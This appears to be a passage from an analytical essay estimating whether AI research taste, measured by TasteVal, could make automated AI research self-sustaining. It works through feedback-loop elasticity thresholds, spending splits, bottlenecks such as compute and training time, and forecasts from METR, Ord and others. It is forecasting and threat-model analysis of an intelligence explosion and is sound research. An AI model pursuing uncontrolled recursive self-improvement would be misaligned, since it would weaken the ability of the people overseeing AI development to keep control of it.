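### Whether the rest of research taste keeps pace

Models choose between research proposals much less well than experts do, and on the existing tests newer models show no clear improvement. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose overall taste is a weighted geometric mean of experimental taste and everything else, including the choice of problems. If everything else stands still and experimental taste has a weight w, overall taste doubles every

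4.6 ÷ w ECI points

With equal weights, that is 9.2 points, slower than the 8 Kokotajlo assumed before TasteVal. The new data would bring his forecast forward only if experimental taste had a weight above about 58%. A lower weight would be enough if the other parts improve somewhat. Nobody has measured the weights, and choosing problems may matter more than its share of working time suggests, because a few senior people set the direction for everyone else.

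A geometric mean is also a fairly generous assumption, since it lets great skill in one part make up for weakness in another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where skill in one part can't do this. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total computing required falls from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of about 1.8 times. However good AI gets at that process, the gain never exceeds 2 times. Growth would speed up, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

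They think such spurts are likely, with bigger gains in work that is easy to verify, such as speeding up a finished model, than in work that is harder to verify, such as designing a new architecture. AI could also get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most work outside research. Even so, an AI system that only optimises benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could spill over into other work.

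### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to ask whether all this is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They follow the feedback loop once round. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

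Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, and past models suggest an elasticity of about 6.5 between algorithmic efficiency and capability. The middle factor must then be greater than

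1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154

The condition is that one extra ECI point must raise research effort by roughly 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

For the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Anthropic staff's estimate that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still doubtful. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, the effect per point is

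ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 0.09, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true effect lower still. But they also expect the effect to be growing, so an average over 16 points could understate the latest models' contribution.

They left research taste to future work, and Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal to add it. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point increases the value of experimental computing by

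ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151

Taste improves only the part of research spending that goes on experiments, so this figure has to be multiplied by that part's share. The rest of an automated laboratory's spending pays for AI researchers, meaning the computing that runs the models themselves. Cunningham and colleagues use γ for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. With a γ of 0.2, an extra ECI point is worth about 22% more copies. The total effect is then

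0.151 × share for experiments + γ × share for AI researchers

Jaffe and Sherburn find that a fully automated laboratory passes the threshold for almost any division of spending if γ is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates of γ between 0.15 and 0.3. The table applies the formula to several divisions of spending, with AI directing every experiment.

| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | γ needed |
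|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| None | 95% | 5% | 0.21 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 30% | 37% | 0.30 |
| 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.47 |

A laboratory that still spends a third of its budget on people passes only if γ is high and experiments take less than about 30% of spending. That seems far from current practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. TasteVal's result therefore matters most for what might happen after full automation, and gives much less reason to expect a self-sustaining acceleration while people still do a large part of the work.

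Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. If part of a better model's value as a researcher is that it chooses better experiments, the formula counts that part twice.

### How firm the threshold is

The taste effect and the threshold are nearly equal, so a small change in either could reverse the conclusion. The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate puts the taste effect between 0.08 and 0.22. At the low end, an automated laboratory that divides its spending equally would need a γ of about 0.23 instead of 0.16.

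The threshold may be even less certain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and research inputs still tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 0.073, below the 0.09 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for today's models. But research inputs have probably grown faster lately, which, for the same progress, means a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

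The same numbers can be expressed in terms of the AI Futures Model. An elasticity of 6.5 means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so at TasteVal's rate taste doubles 0.98 times per doubling of effective compute. A return to research of 1 corresponds to a β of 1. At that value, taste would grow slightly too slowly for a taste-only singularity, yet 88% of the simulations with Kokotajlo's other parameters have one. Whether one occurs depends on how much harder research gets as software improves, as much as on how fast taste grows.

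### Limits that taste cannot remove

Better taste reduces the compute needed for experiments, but new algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, algorithmic improvements help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. An automated laboratory could then produce many better algorithms but gain little from them until it had more chips. They also cite an argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in training data. Better taste might help with choosing data, which some TasteVal tasks test, but it can't supply information that nobody has collected.

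Time is another limit. In an analysis that Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time needed to train each generation of models can't shrink to zero. He expects that with automated research, progress will speed up for a while, continue at a faster steady rate, and then level off as it nears various limits. An acceleration that eventually ends can still be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

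More chips can't fully replace time either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after research is automated. Ord's study of AI agents working in groups gives an idea of how much is lost by splitting up work, with ten times as many agents achieving only about as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. Ord had hoped the loss would be greater, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

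Better taste eases this limit because researchers need fewer rounds of trial and error, which have to happen one after another. It doesn't shorten a final training run that takes months.

### What forecasters and sceptics add

Forecasters were already shortening their timelines before TasteVal. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its makers' previous model had. Three months later, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had moved back towards shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029. A forecast that now cites TasteVal may therefore give an early date largely because of other evidence.

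Other forecasters gave acceleration a much lower chance. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, experts put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and experienced forecasters put it at 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Clark's 60%, since a model could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress. They are also more than a year old and predate the evidence from 2026.

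A July note (METR, 2026) gives the views of Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind the threshold. They call their calibration "very loose" and do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate of 0.09 is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration has begun, but a poor basis for predicting that none will begin in 2027.

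METR's November assessment, which found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, is more direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If that figure is right, progress without AI assistance would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is a sizeable feedback effect, but a single doubling doesn't show that the pace will keep rising by itself.

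Salvaggio is sceptical of the assessment because Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure. His criticism applies only partly to TasteVal, because a philanthropic funder paid for it, though its tasks are also secret.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could publish to help settle these questions. They would most like to know how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI. A randomised trial could also give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much each team achieved. If the models were one ECI point apart, the result could be compared directly with the 15% threshold.
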